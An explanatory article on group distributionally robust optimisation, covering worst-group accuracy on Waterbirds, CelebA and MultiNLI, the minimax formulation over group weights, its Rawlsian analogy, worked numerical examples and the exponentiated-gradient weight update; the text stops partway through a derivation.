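# Group DRO: training neural networks to minimise the worst group's loss

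## Why good average accuracy can hide a failing group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) is a method for training machine learning models on data that falls into several known groups. It tries to minimise the loss on whichever group the model handles worst, while ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the data. The name comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which means training for the worst of many possible test distributions instead of for a single one. Researchers had already used the group version for shifts in label proportions and in data sources. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) applied it to large neural networks that can fit all their training data. The paper also introduced a training algorithm with convergence guarantees and set up three benchmark tasks that later papers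 still use.

### Loss, groups and the average

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and predicts a label $y$, such as the type of bird in it. A loss function $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ gives a model with parameters $\theta$ a non-negative score for its prediction on one example, where lower is better. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Accuracy is a cruder measure that counts only how often the top-ranked label is correct.

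Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard training procedure. It looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

Now split the examples into $m$ groups, where group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and an average training loss of $\hat L_g(\theta)$. The quantity that ERM minimises is then

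$$\sum_{g=1}^{m}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat L_g(\theta),$$

so each group counts in proportion to its size. That is a sensible objective if future data has the same proportions and nobody minds where the errors fall. But a group with 1% of the examples contributes only a hundredth of its loss to the total, and a model can do very badly there at almost no cost.

### Waterbirds

The usual example in this field is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built to study this problem. They started from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which has photographs of 200 species and a pixel-level outline of every bird. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as "waterbirds", and all other species as "landbirds". Then they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a dataset of landscapes and other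 locations. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The remaining 5% of each type have the opposite background. Bird type is the label, and background is called the spurious attribute. Each combination of label and attribute is a group, so there are four groups. The correlation between label and attribute is spurious, meaning that it holds for most training examples but fails in some groups. The training counts below also appear, with the test counts, in *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on another method for the same problem. The error rates are for an ERM-trained network and come from Sagawa and colleagues' slides presenting their work.

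| Group | Training images | Test images | ERM test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 0.4% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 21% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 40% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 5% |

A rule that classified each image by its background alone would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It would misclassify every image in the two minority groups.

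In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, starting from pretrained weights. With ERM it reached 97.3% average test accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, was 60.0%. That group was waterbirds on land, and random guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%. A network that relied only on the background would have scored zero on this group, so this one had learned something about the birds, but not enough to classify them reliably against a land background. The background is probably not the only cause of the errors, because landbirds make up 77% of the training images, which also biases the network towards answering "landbird" in unclear cases.

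The 97.3% average depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues divided each bird type in the test set equally between the two backgrounds, because a test set with the training proportions would hold too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. They then computed accuracy in each group and weighted the groups by their shares of the *training* set, so that the average would still describe data like the training data. With those weights, the error rates in the table give an average accuracy of about 97.3%. If the same four error rates are weighted by the number of test images instead, the average is about 87%. The choice of weights therefore helps hide the failing group, and readers who compare "average accuracy" across papers need to know which weights each one used. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious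 Backgrounds*, for instance, drop the training-share weights because some of their experiments have different groups in training and in testing.

Sagawa and colleagues also used the same even split of backgrounds in the validation set, the held-out data for choosing settings such as the learning rate. They point out that this is not typical. A validation set drawn at random from skewed training data would have only a handful of examples from the rarest group.

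### How well the Waterbirds gap has held up

Newer runs of plain ERM score above 60% in the worst group, though the gap remains. Roder and Schweighofer report 93.6% overall accuracy and 74.9% in the worst group with a ResNet50. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, got 90.8% and 73.2% with the same kind of network.

*MaskTune* (2022) describes two faults in the dataset. Some of the Places scenes already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" may also show a waterbird, and some landbird species are labelled as waterbirds. With the stray-bird images removed and the labels corrected, ERM reached 80.8% in the worst group. *MaskTune* attributes the improvement over the 2019 figure of 60% to these repairs. However, the two 2026 runs reached 73–75% on data with the original group counts, so differences in training probably account for more of the improvement than the repairs do.

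Some label errors are still in circulation, and they can affect the worst-group figure. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) includes a species list that marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds. All three names contain the letters "tern", so a careless text search for terns is a likely cause. At roughly 29 test images per species, these three would supply about 87 of the 1,284 test images labelled as waterbirds, or nearly 7%. A network that correctly classifies a meadowlark in a forest as a landbird is then marked wrong, and the error counts against waterbirds on land, the group that sets the worst-group figure.

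A larger pretrained network can narrow the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. In *$A^2$*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) fitted an ordinary linear classifier to the outputs of DINOv2, a family of image networks pretrained without labels, and left the networks unchanged. On Waterbirds, the smallest DINOv2 model gave 88.7% test accuracy overall and 72.7% in the worst group. The largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, gave 97.8% and 92.8%. Good pretrained features therefore remove most of the problem on Waterbirds, but the same large model reached only 79.7% overall and 52.4% in the worst group on a hard version of Spawrious, a set of computer-generated images with deliberately misleading backgrounds. Telling a general-purpose model what to ignore is not enough either. Roder and Schweighofer prompted Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text, to disregard the background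 in Waterbirds, without any training on the task. It scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% in the worst group.

### CelebA and MultiNLI

Waterbirds is small and artificial. The other two standard tasks are larger, and their correlations come from the data as collected.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, as recorded in the dataset's annotations. The 162,770 training images show 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women, and 1,387 blond men. Blond men are under 1% of the training data and about 6% of the blond people in it. In the ERM run of Luo and colleagues, average accuracy was 95.5% and worst-group accuracy was 44.6%, so newer training runs have helped much less here than on Waterbirds. The test set has only 180 blond men, so one image changes their accuracy by more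 than half a percentage point, and small differences between methods on CelebA deserve little weight.

In MultiNLI, a language task, each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and they often used negation to write contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis as the spurious attribute. Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of these words gives six groups. Of the 206,175 training pairs, 14,671 have a negation word in the hypothesis, and 76% of those are contradictions. The smallest group, with 1,521 pairs, is entailment with negation. In an example from *Mind the GAP*, the premise is that the postal service's total cost in 1988 was about $36,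 and the hypothesis is that the service cost citizens almost nothing in the late 1980s. The premise entails the hypothesis, but a model that treats "nothing" as a sign of contradiction will get it wrong.

### Perfect training accuracy and the generalisation gap

In large networks, a failing group often does not show high training loss. An overparameterised network has enough capacity to fit every training example, and when it does so, which is called interpolation, training error is zero in every group. Older statistical theory treated a perfect fit as a warning that a model had fitted noise and would do badly on new data, but neural networks often fit perfectly and still do well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts that once a class of models is large enough to fit the training data perfectly, test error can start to fall again, even below the best level of smaller models.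 *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also describes networks with zero training error and excellent performance on test data.

Those observations are about averages. The generalisation gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on training data, and one can take it separately for each group:

$$\delta_g = L_g(\theta) - \hat L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the expected loss on fresh examples from group $g$. When a network interpolates, the training loss is close to zero and the gap is practically the whole of the test loss. The ERM network of 2019 had 100% training accuracy on Waterbirds in all four groups. Measured in accuracy, its gap was 2.7 percentage points on average and 40 points for waterbirds on land. Nothing in its training accuracy pointed to the failure, which is awkward for any method that works by shifting attention to groups with high training loss.

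Regularisation is any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Work on Group DRO repeatedly uses two such measures. An L2 penalty adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the training loss to discourage large parameter values, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The usual $\lambda$ for a ResNet50 is 0.0001, which was too weak to stop the network from fitting every Waterbirds training image. Early stopping ends training after a small number of epochs (passes through the training data), before the fit is perfect. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needed either a much stronger L2 penalty or much earlier stopping than usual to deliver most of its benefit.

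### What Group DRO assumes

Group DRO trains on triplets $(x,y,g)$, where $g$ is the example's group label. Someone has to decide beforehand which groups matter and then annotate the examples, which can be expensive. At test time the model receives only $x$. In Waterbirds, giving it $g$ would reveal the answer, because the group includes the bird type. The group labels affect the training loss, but the resulting single classifier has to work for all groups without them.

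The remaining assumption concerns what may change between training and use. Write $P_g$ for the distribution of examples within group $g$. The training distribution is some mixture of $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and Group DRO prepares for a test distribution that can be any other mixture of the same components:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1\Big\}.$$

In optimisation, $\mathcal{Q}$ is called the uncertainty set. Only the proportions $q_g$ vary, while each $P_g$ stays fixed, which *ProME* (2026) calls subpopulation shift. The set is wide enough to include a test set made up entirely of waterbirds on land. This also makes worst-group accuracy a natural yardstick. Accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can never fall below the lowest of them. For the 2019 ERM network, accuracy would be about 83% on an equal mix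 of the four groups and 60% on the least favourable mix.

The set is narrow in other respects. It does not contain a waterbird in a desert, a change of camera that blurs every picture, or new species within an existing group. It also does not help a group that has no training examples. Roder and Schweighofer tested that case by deleting both minority groups from the Waterbirds training data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, and ERM's fell from 74.9% to 33.4%.

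## From the worst group's loss to a game over group weights

Group DRO has to prepare for every mixture of the known groups, and it does this through their separate expected losses $L_g(\theta)$. It looks for the model whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}} L_g(\theta).$$

Training uses the averages $\hat L_g$ in place of the expected losses $L_g$, and Sagawa and colleagues call the largest average the empirical worst-group risk. This objective does not weight groups by size, so in Waterbirds the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Size matters only because 56 images give a poorer estimate of $L_g$.

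The inner maximum is awkward to optimise because it is taken over a discrete list of groups. A small change in $\theta$ can make a different group the worst one, and the objective's gradient then jumps from one group's gradient to another's. The standard remedy is to maximise over group weights instead.

### Why the maximum over weights equals the maximum over groups

The group weights $q$ are the mixture proportions from the definition of the uncertainty set. The possible weight vectors form the simplex $\Delta_m$, which is a line segment for two groups, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. At each corner, a single group has all the weight. For a fixed model $\theta$, $M$ is the largest group loss and $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$ is the weighted loss.

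No weight vector can push it above $M$, because every $L_g(\theta)$ is at most $M$ and the weights sum to one:

$$\sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta)\ \le\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g M\ =\ M.$$

The corner that belongs to the worst group reaches $M$ exactly. The two maxima are therefore equal:

$$\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta)\ =\ \max_{g} L_g(\theta).$$

The weighted loss is linear in $q$, so with three groups its graph over the triangle of weights is flat and reaches its maximum at a corner. If two groups tie for the worst loss, the whole edge between their corners reaches that maximum. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, apply the same linearity to any set of candidate weights. Adding all blends of the candidates leaves the maximum loss unchanged, so protecting against three plausible test mixtures also protects against every blend of them.

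Putting the weights into the objective gives

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The relaxed objective equals the original at every $\theta$, so the two have the same best models. The relaxation also introduces weights that can change gradually. The derivative of the weighted loss with respect to $q_g$ is $L_g(\theta)$, so an algorithm can raise the weights of high-loss groups a little at a time, as the training procedure does.

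*Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) describes the problem as a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks $\theta$ to lower the weighted loss, and an adversary picks $q$ to raise it. The adversary is a mathematical device that represents uncertainty about which mixture of groups the model will encounter.

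### What the objective takes from Rawls

The same minimax pattern appears in political philosophy. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) present *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* as a direct application of John Rawls's theory of distributive justice, with predictive accuracy as the resource to share out. They define Rawls's difference principle as maximising the welfare of the worst-off group.

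Rawls's own principle is more specifically about economic systems. In his 2001 wording, quoted in *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, social and economic inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged members of society". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, this means the least advantaged must be better off than under any alternative economic system, and the inequalities in question are those of income, wealth, powers and prerogatives.

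The loss version has the same form as that comparison, with models in place of economic systems, groups in place of social positions, and expected loss in place of income and the rest. For each model, we look only at the group with the highest loss, which may differ between models, and then choose the model for which that loss is lowest. Unequal losses are acceptable if evening them out would not help the worst group.

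The analogy with Rawls's difference principle leaves out a good deal. Rawls also requires equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and a training loss has no counterpart to either. His subject is the basic structure of society, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, which is far broader than a single classifier. The least advantaged are people, while a group in Group DRO may be a set of photographs of waterbirds against forest backgrounds. The analogy is closer when the groups are demographic, but even then the loss on a prediction task reflects only a small part of how well off anybody is.

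Hashimoto and colleagues also use Rawls's claim that the difference principle is stable because minorities consent to it and try to maintain it. In their model, users leave a service when it works badly for them. A neglected group then supplies less data, ERM fits it even worse in the next round, and a system that started out fair can become unfair.

They acknowledge that the objective also inherits the standard criticisms of Rawls. They cite Altham's complaint that the principle concerns an abstract worst-off group instead of actual demographic groups or individuals, Mueller and colleagues' charge of extreme risk aversion, and Harsanyi's alternative, a utilitarianism with diminishing returns. The charge of risk aversion applies directly to the worst-group objective, under which a tiny improvement for the worst-off 1% of the data justifies a large rise in loss for the other 99%, as long as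 the 99% do not become the worst-off themselves. Improvements outside the worst group also have no effect on the objective. Soma and colleagues mention a stricter criterion, lexicographic minimax fairness, which lowers the worst loss first, then the second worst, and so on.

Mohri and colleagues call minimising the largest loss over protected classes "good-intent fairness". They note that it addresses bias from the training procedure but not bias in the data. If the salaries in a dataset reflect discrimination against women, a model that predicts those salaries equally well for women and men will reproduce the discrimination.

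### From balls around the data to mixtures of groups

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to protect groups that nobody had labelled, such as speakers with a minority accent, so they let the adversary reweight individual examples instead of whole groups. The reweighted data had to stay within a divergence ball, the set of all distributions whose divergence (a numerical measure of difference) from the original data is at most some radius $r$. They used the chi-squared divergence and showed that, for a minority group with a share $\alpha$ of the data, the worst-case loss over a ball of radius $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ is an upper bound on the group's loss.

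For a group with a 10% share, that radius is 81. The group's own chi-squared divergence from the data is at most $1/\alpha-1=9$, so the ball is much larger than necessary, and most of the distributions in it don't correspond to any recognisable group. The bound is tight if everyone within a group has the same loss, but loose if a group with a low average loss has a small tail of very high losses. The adversary then puts its weight on the tail, and training focuses on a group that was already doing well. Mislabelled examples cause a similar problem because they also have high losses and can look just like a minority. Hashimoto and colleagues considered their method unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminality or admissions, partly because the minorities it protects may not be those that have historically been treated unfairly.

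Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a more basic problem with divergence balls in classification. Suppose the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The adversary does best by shifting weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones until it reaches the edge of the ball. For a given ball, the resulting worst-case error depends only on the model's ordinary error rate and rises with it until it reaches 100%. Below that ceiling, both criteria rank models in the same order, so they select the same classifier. Smooth training losses do not solve the problem. For binary classifiers, Hu and colleagues showed that training against the ball amounts to ERM with a steeper loss, which mostly makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

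They traced this to the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. To fix it, they had the user sort the data into groups and let the adversary change only the groups' proportions, still within a divergence ball. All examples in a group then gain or lose weight together, so the adversary can no longer pick out the mistakes.

Their experiments, published in 2018, used linear classifiers on eight datasets, with the classes as groups. Training against the example-level ball gave a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight. Under the worst reweighting of the classes, it beat ERM on two datasets, while the grouped version beat ERM on seven. The grouped version had the advantage of being trained for that test, and its ordinary error was higher than ERM's on seven datasets. Later work on neural networks has kept the grouping but varied the limits on the weights.

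Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, found the same pessimism with text. An adversary that can choose any set of sentences will choose the strangest ones. In their toy corpus of six sentences, one is ungrammatical and very rare, and an adversary with enough freedom makes the model give all six the same probability. They let the adversary mix topics instead, using a clustering algorithm to assign each sentence to a topic, and wrote training as a game between the model and the topic distribution. They also capped the weights and subtracted a baseline to account for difficult topics.

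Mohri and colleagues came to mixtures through federated learning, in which phones or other clients jointly train one model without pooling their data. Standard federated training weights each client by its amount of data, but the proportions at test time may be quite different. They give an example in which more data cannot fix badly chosen weights. Two clients have identical inputs, but the first client's labels are all 1, while the second's are 0 and 1 equally often. With equal amounts of data, however large, ERM gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, and the second client's cross-entropy loss is $\ln(4/\sqrt3)\approx 0.84$. A probability of 1/2 would give both clients a loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

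In the version that Sagawa and colleagues applied to large networks, $q$ can be any point on the simplex. Waterbirds has four groups, so the adversary can choose three weights freely, compared with 4,794 if it weighted individual images. The objective can still be too pessimistic, depending on how the groups are chosen. Soma and colleagues warn that a few outlier groups, which automatic grouping may well produce, can dominate it.

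How pessimistic a ball is depends on the distance that defines it, and with a suitable distance a ball can reproduce Group DRO. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, Chen, Shi and Soh (2026) recover Group DRO, for groups of equal size, from a ball with radius zero. They use the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of points using only the distances within each set. Two examples are at distance 1 if they share a group and at distance 2 if they do not, and the reference is a set of $n$ points all at distance 1 from each other. The only distributions that match this pattern exactly are those spread evenly over one whole group of $n$ examples. The ball therefore contains only the corners of the simplex, which are enough because the expected loss is linear in the group weights and so reaches its maximum at a corner.

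### A two-group example

A model with a single parameter is enough to see where the game settles. Let the group losses be

$$L_A(\theta)=\theta^2,\qquad L_B(\theta)=(\theta-1)^2+0.2.$$

Group A's loss is lowest at $\theta=0$ and group B's at $\theta=1$, where it is still 0.2. If B has weight $b$ and A has weight $1-b$, the derivative of the weighted loss is $2(1-b)\theta+2b(\theta-1)$. This is zero at $\theta=b$, so the best $\theta$ for any fixed weights equals the weight on B. Substituting $\theta=b$ gives a weighted loss of $1.2b-b^2$.

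| Weights on A and B | Best $\theta$ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Worst loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The first row shows ERM on data with nine examples from A for every one from B. The model ends up close to A's optimum, and B's loss is about a hundred times A's.

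The minimax solution is $\theta=0.6$. B has the larger loss below this value and A has the larger loss above it, so raising $\theta$ from 0.1 lowers the worst loss until the two curves cross. They cross where $\theta^2=(\theta-1)^2+0.2$, which simplifies to $2\theta=1.2$, and both losses there are 0.36. Moving $\theta$ in either direction would raise one of the losses. On the 90/10 data, this model's average loss is 0.36, more than three times ERM's 0.11, but its worst loss is nearly two thirds lower.

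This answer does not depend on the 90/10 split. Weighting the groups equally would instead give $\theta=0.5$ and leave B with a loss of 0.45. The minimax solution puts additional weight on B because of its floor, the 0.2 of loss that no choice of $\theta$ can remove. Without that floor, the minimax solution would also be $\theta=0.5$. The objective therefore favours a group with unavoidable loss, even though training cannot reduce that loss, and some later objectives subtract the floor for this reason.

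The two groups' losses need not be equal at the minimax solution. If B's floor were 1.5, the solution would be $\theta=1$, with a loss of 1 on A and 1.5 on B. All the weight would be on B, and raising A's loss would not lower B's.

### The saddle point, and why convex losses have one

The pair $\theta=0.6$ and $q=(0.4,0.6)$ is a saddle point, which means that neither player can gain by changing alone. With these weights, $\theta=0.6$ minimises the weighted loss, so the learner cannot do better. The adversary cannot raise the loss either, because the group losses are equal at $\theta=0.6$ and every weight vector gives 0.36. However, $(0.4,0.6)$ is the only weight vector for which $\theta=0.6$ is the learner's best choice.

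So in this example, ordinary training with the right fixed weights finds the robust model. Sagawa and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that such weights exist if the loss is continuous and convex, and if the set of allowed models and the set of test distributions are convex, closed and bounded. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. The proof for Group DRO, with $F(\theta,q)=\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, is as follows.

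1. $F$ is convex in $\theta$ and linear in $q$. Because the sets are closed and bounded, some model $\theta^*$ achieves the smallest value of $\max_q F(\theta,q)$, and some weight vector $q^*$ achieves the largest value of $\min_\theta F(\theta,q)$.
2. A minimax theorem says that the order of play makes no difference under these conditions, so that $\max_q\min_\theta F(\theta,q)=\min_\theta\max_q F(\theta,q)$. Call this common value $V$.
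3. $F(\theta^*,q^*)$ is at most $\max_q F(\theta^*,q)$, which equals $V$. It is also at least $\min_\theta F(\theta,q^*)$, which equals $V$ too. Hence $F(\theta^*,q^*)=\min_\theta F(\theta,q^*)$, and $\theta^*$ minimises the loss with weights $q^*$.

The table gives a numerical example of step 2. The lowest value in the worst-loss column and the highest value in the weighted-loss column are both 0.36.

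By the proposition, the robust model minimises the weighted loss, but other models may minimise it too. For example, if $L_A=\theta$ and $L_B=1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the robust model is $\theta=0.5$ and the saddle-point weights are equal. With equal weights, the weighted loss is 0.5 for every $\theta$, so training could stop at $\theta=0$, where B's loss is 1. This can't happen with strictly convex losses, such as the quadratic ones above, because their weighted loss has only one minimiser.

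### A non-convex counterexample

A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, and Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the equivalence can fail without convexity. It has two equally common data points, each its own group, and a parameter between 0 and 1. At the robust solution $\theta^*$, the larger of the two losses is 0.6. At another parameter value, $\theta_1$, the model does well on the first point but has a loss of 1.0 on the second, and at a third value, $\theta_2$, the reverse is true. The weighted loss is lowest at $\theta_1$ when the first point has the larger weight and at $\theta_2$ when the second does, so every fixed weighting produces a model with a worst loss of 1.0.

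Suppose, for example, that both losses are 0.6 at $\theta^*$ and that the low losses at $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are zero. Every weighted average at $\theta^*$ is then 0.6. At $\theta_1$ the weighted loss equals the weight on the second point, which is at most 0.5 if the first point has at least half the weight. If the second point has more than half, the same argument applies to $\theta_2$. So for any weights, at least one of the lopsided models has a lower weighted loss than $\theta^*$.

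Step 2 of the proof fails because the order of play now matters. An adversary that must fix its weights first can force a loss of only 0.5, while one that moves after seeing the model can force 0.6. Tossing a coin to choose between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would reduce the expected loss on each point to 0.5, but Group DRO has to return a single model. Under some regularity conditions, $\theta^*$ is still a stationary point of a weighted loss, meaning that the gradient there is zero, but it need not be a minimum.

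The counterexample has one parameter. It rules out a general theorem for non-convex losses, but it is not evidence that a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds lacks good fixed group weights.

### Why finding the weights means solving the game

Even if suitable weights exist, someone has to find them. The saddle-point weights $q^*$ maximise the function

$$D(q)=\min_{\theta}\sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta),$$

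and this maximisation is the same game with the adversary moving first. Sagawa and colleagues call it a dual DRO problem and conclude that reweighting is no easier to carry out than DRO itself. In the two-group example, $D$ has the closed form $1.2b-b^2$, and the best $b$ is easy to read off. For a neural network, each value of $D$ would take a complete training run with one set of weights, and the search would cover $m-1$ dimensions.

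The right weights depend on how quickly each group's loss falls and how low it can go. Nobody knows either before training, and they can't be worked out from group sizes. The most common fixed choice is to weight each group in inverse proportion to its size. This would put equal weight on A and B and give a worst loss of 0.45, when 0.36 is possible. A practical alternative is to adjust $\theta$ and $q$ together within a single training run.

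## How the group weights are updated during training

Sagawa and colleagues' Algorithm 1 updates the model and the group weights together. It has two step sizes, $\eta_q$ for the group weights and $\eta_\theta$, the usual learning rate, for the model. Implementations normally start from equal weights, $q_g=1/m$.

### One step of Algorithm 1

Each step $t$ goes as follows.

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for all $m$ groups.
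2. Draw one example $(x,y)$ from that group.
3. Let $\ell_t(\theta)$ be the loss on this example. Compute it for the current model and multiply the group's weight by the exponential of $\eta_q$ times the result:
$$q'_g = e^{\eta_q\,\ell_t(\theta^{(t-1)})}\,q_g^{(t-1)}.$$
The other groups keep their weights for the moment.
4. Divide every weight by the new total, so that the weights sum to one again. The result is $q^{(t)}$.
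5. Take a gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's new weight:
$$\theta^{(t)}=\theta^{(t-1)}-q_g^{(t)}\,\eta_\theta\,\nabla\ell_t(\theta^{(t-1)}).$$

Suppose there are four groups with equal weights, $\eta_q$ is 0.01, and the drawn example has a loss of 1.5. The weight of that example's group rises from 0.25 to 0.2528, and the other three fall to 0.2491. Losses are never negative, so the drawn group never loses weight, even if it is the easiest. High-loss groups end up with more weight only over many draws, because all groups are drawn about equally often and a high-loss group's weight rises more each time it is drawn.

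The uniform draw in line 1 also keeps the model step correct on average. Each group comes up with probability $1/m$, so the expected direction of the step is

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^m q_g^{(t)}\,\nabla L_g(\theta^{(t-1)}),$$

if we ignore the small change that the current draw makes to $q$. That is the downhill direction of the weighted loss in the game, shortened by a factor of $m$. Drawing at random from the whole Waterbirds training set instead would bring up landbirds on land 62 times as often as waterbirds on land, and the group weights would first have to undo that imbalance.

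Line 3 uses an exponential because the weights have to stay on the simplex. Ordinary gradient ascent would add $\eta_q$ times the loss to the weight, and the algorithm would then need a separate step to bring the weights back onto the simplex, which can set some of them to exactly zero. Multiplying by a positive number and rescaling avoids this. The exponentiated gradient update also gives the exact solution of a small optimisation problem:

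$$q^{(t)}=\arg\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\Big\{\eta_q\sum_{g} q_g\,\ell_g-\sum_g q_g\ln\frac{q_g}{q_g^{(t-1)}}\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell_g$ is the loss just observed for group $g$, or zero if the group was not drawn. The first sum is larger when high-loss groups have more weight. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new weights are from the old ones. At the maximum, $\eta_q\ell_g-\ln(q_g/q_g^{(t-1)})$ has the same value for every group, so $q_g$ must be proportional to $q_g^{(t-1)}e^{\eta_q\ell_g}$. A small $\eta_q$ gives the divergence more influence relative to the first sum, so the weights change slowly.

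### Why a soft update replaced the choice of the worst group

Oren and colleagues had used a much more abrupt rule for language models. They kept a running average of each topic's loss and capped each topic's weight at its share of the training data divided by a number $\alpha$. At every step they gave topics their full cap in order of average loss, highest first, until no weight was left.

Suppose $\alpha=0.2$ and three topics make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the data, with average losses of 40, 30 and 60. The third topic has the highest loss, so it gets its maximum weight of 0.5. The first topic gets the remaining 0.5, and the second gets nothing. A training sentence from the third topic then counts five times as much as it would in ordinary training, while sentences from the second have no effect. If the first topic's average loss later falls from just above the second's 30 to just below it,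 its whole weight of 0.5 moves to the second topic at once. With a small enough $\alpha$, all the weight goes to the topic with the highest loss.

Oren and colleagues found that training could become unstable at small $\alpha$. They kept $\alpha$ at 0.2 or higher and each topic's weight at a tenth or more of its training share, and they replaced the plain running averages with moving averages that favour recent losses. With these changes, training reliably reached similar validation losses. But their method had no convergence guarantee. Sagawa and colleagues, who still saw instability with it in some settings, regard the gradient-based update of $q$ as their main improvement because it made training more stable and allowed a convergence proof.

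The two-group game with its solution at $\theta=0.6$ shows the problem with giving all the weight to the worse group. The saddle-point weights are 0.4 and 0.6, but this rule can only produce 0 and 1. Below 0.6 the model moves towards B's optimum at 1, and above 0.6 towards A's at 0, so with a fixed learning rate it keeps jumping across the solution. Very small steps keep the jumps small when the losses are exact, but with noisy estimates the rule will often pick the wrong group near a tie. The soft update can settle at intermediate weights, and a small error in a loss estimate shifts them only slightly.

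### Four groups with constant losses

For a longer example, suppose four groups have constant losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5, with equal starting weights and $\eta_q=0.01$. We update all four weights at every step to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Step | Group 1 (loss 0.1) | Group 2 (loss 0.2) | Group 3 (loss 0.4) | Group 4 (loss 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
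| 1 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.250 | 0.252 |
| 100 | 0.133 | 0.147 | 0.180 | 0.540 |
| 200 | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.089 | 0.803 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.994 |

Each step changes the weights only slightly, but the changes compound. Group 4 has more than half the weight after 88 steps and nearly all of it after 500. Algorithm 1 updates only one group per step, so with four groups it would need about four times as many steps.

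In real training, the model fits group 4 better as that group's weight grows, so the group's loss falls and its weight grows more slowly. The weight approaches 1 only if the group's loss stays above the others' no matter how the model changes.

### The weights depend on each group's summed losses

The table follows from a formula that also holds when the losses change. Write $\ell_g^{(s)}$ for group $g$'s loss at step $s$. One update turns $q_g$ into $q_g e^{\eta_q\ell_g^{(1)}}$ divided by a constant that is the same for every group. The next update multiplies by $e^{\eta_q\ell_g^{(2)}}$ and divides by another shared constant. After $t$ updates the exponents have added up, and a single rescaling can replace all the earlier ones:

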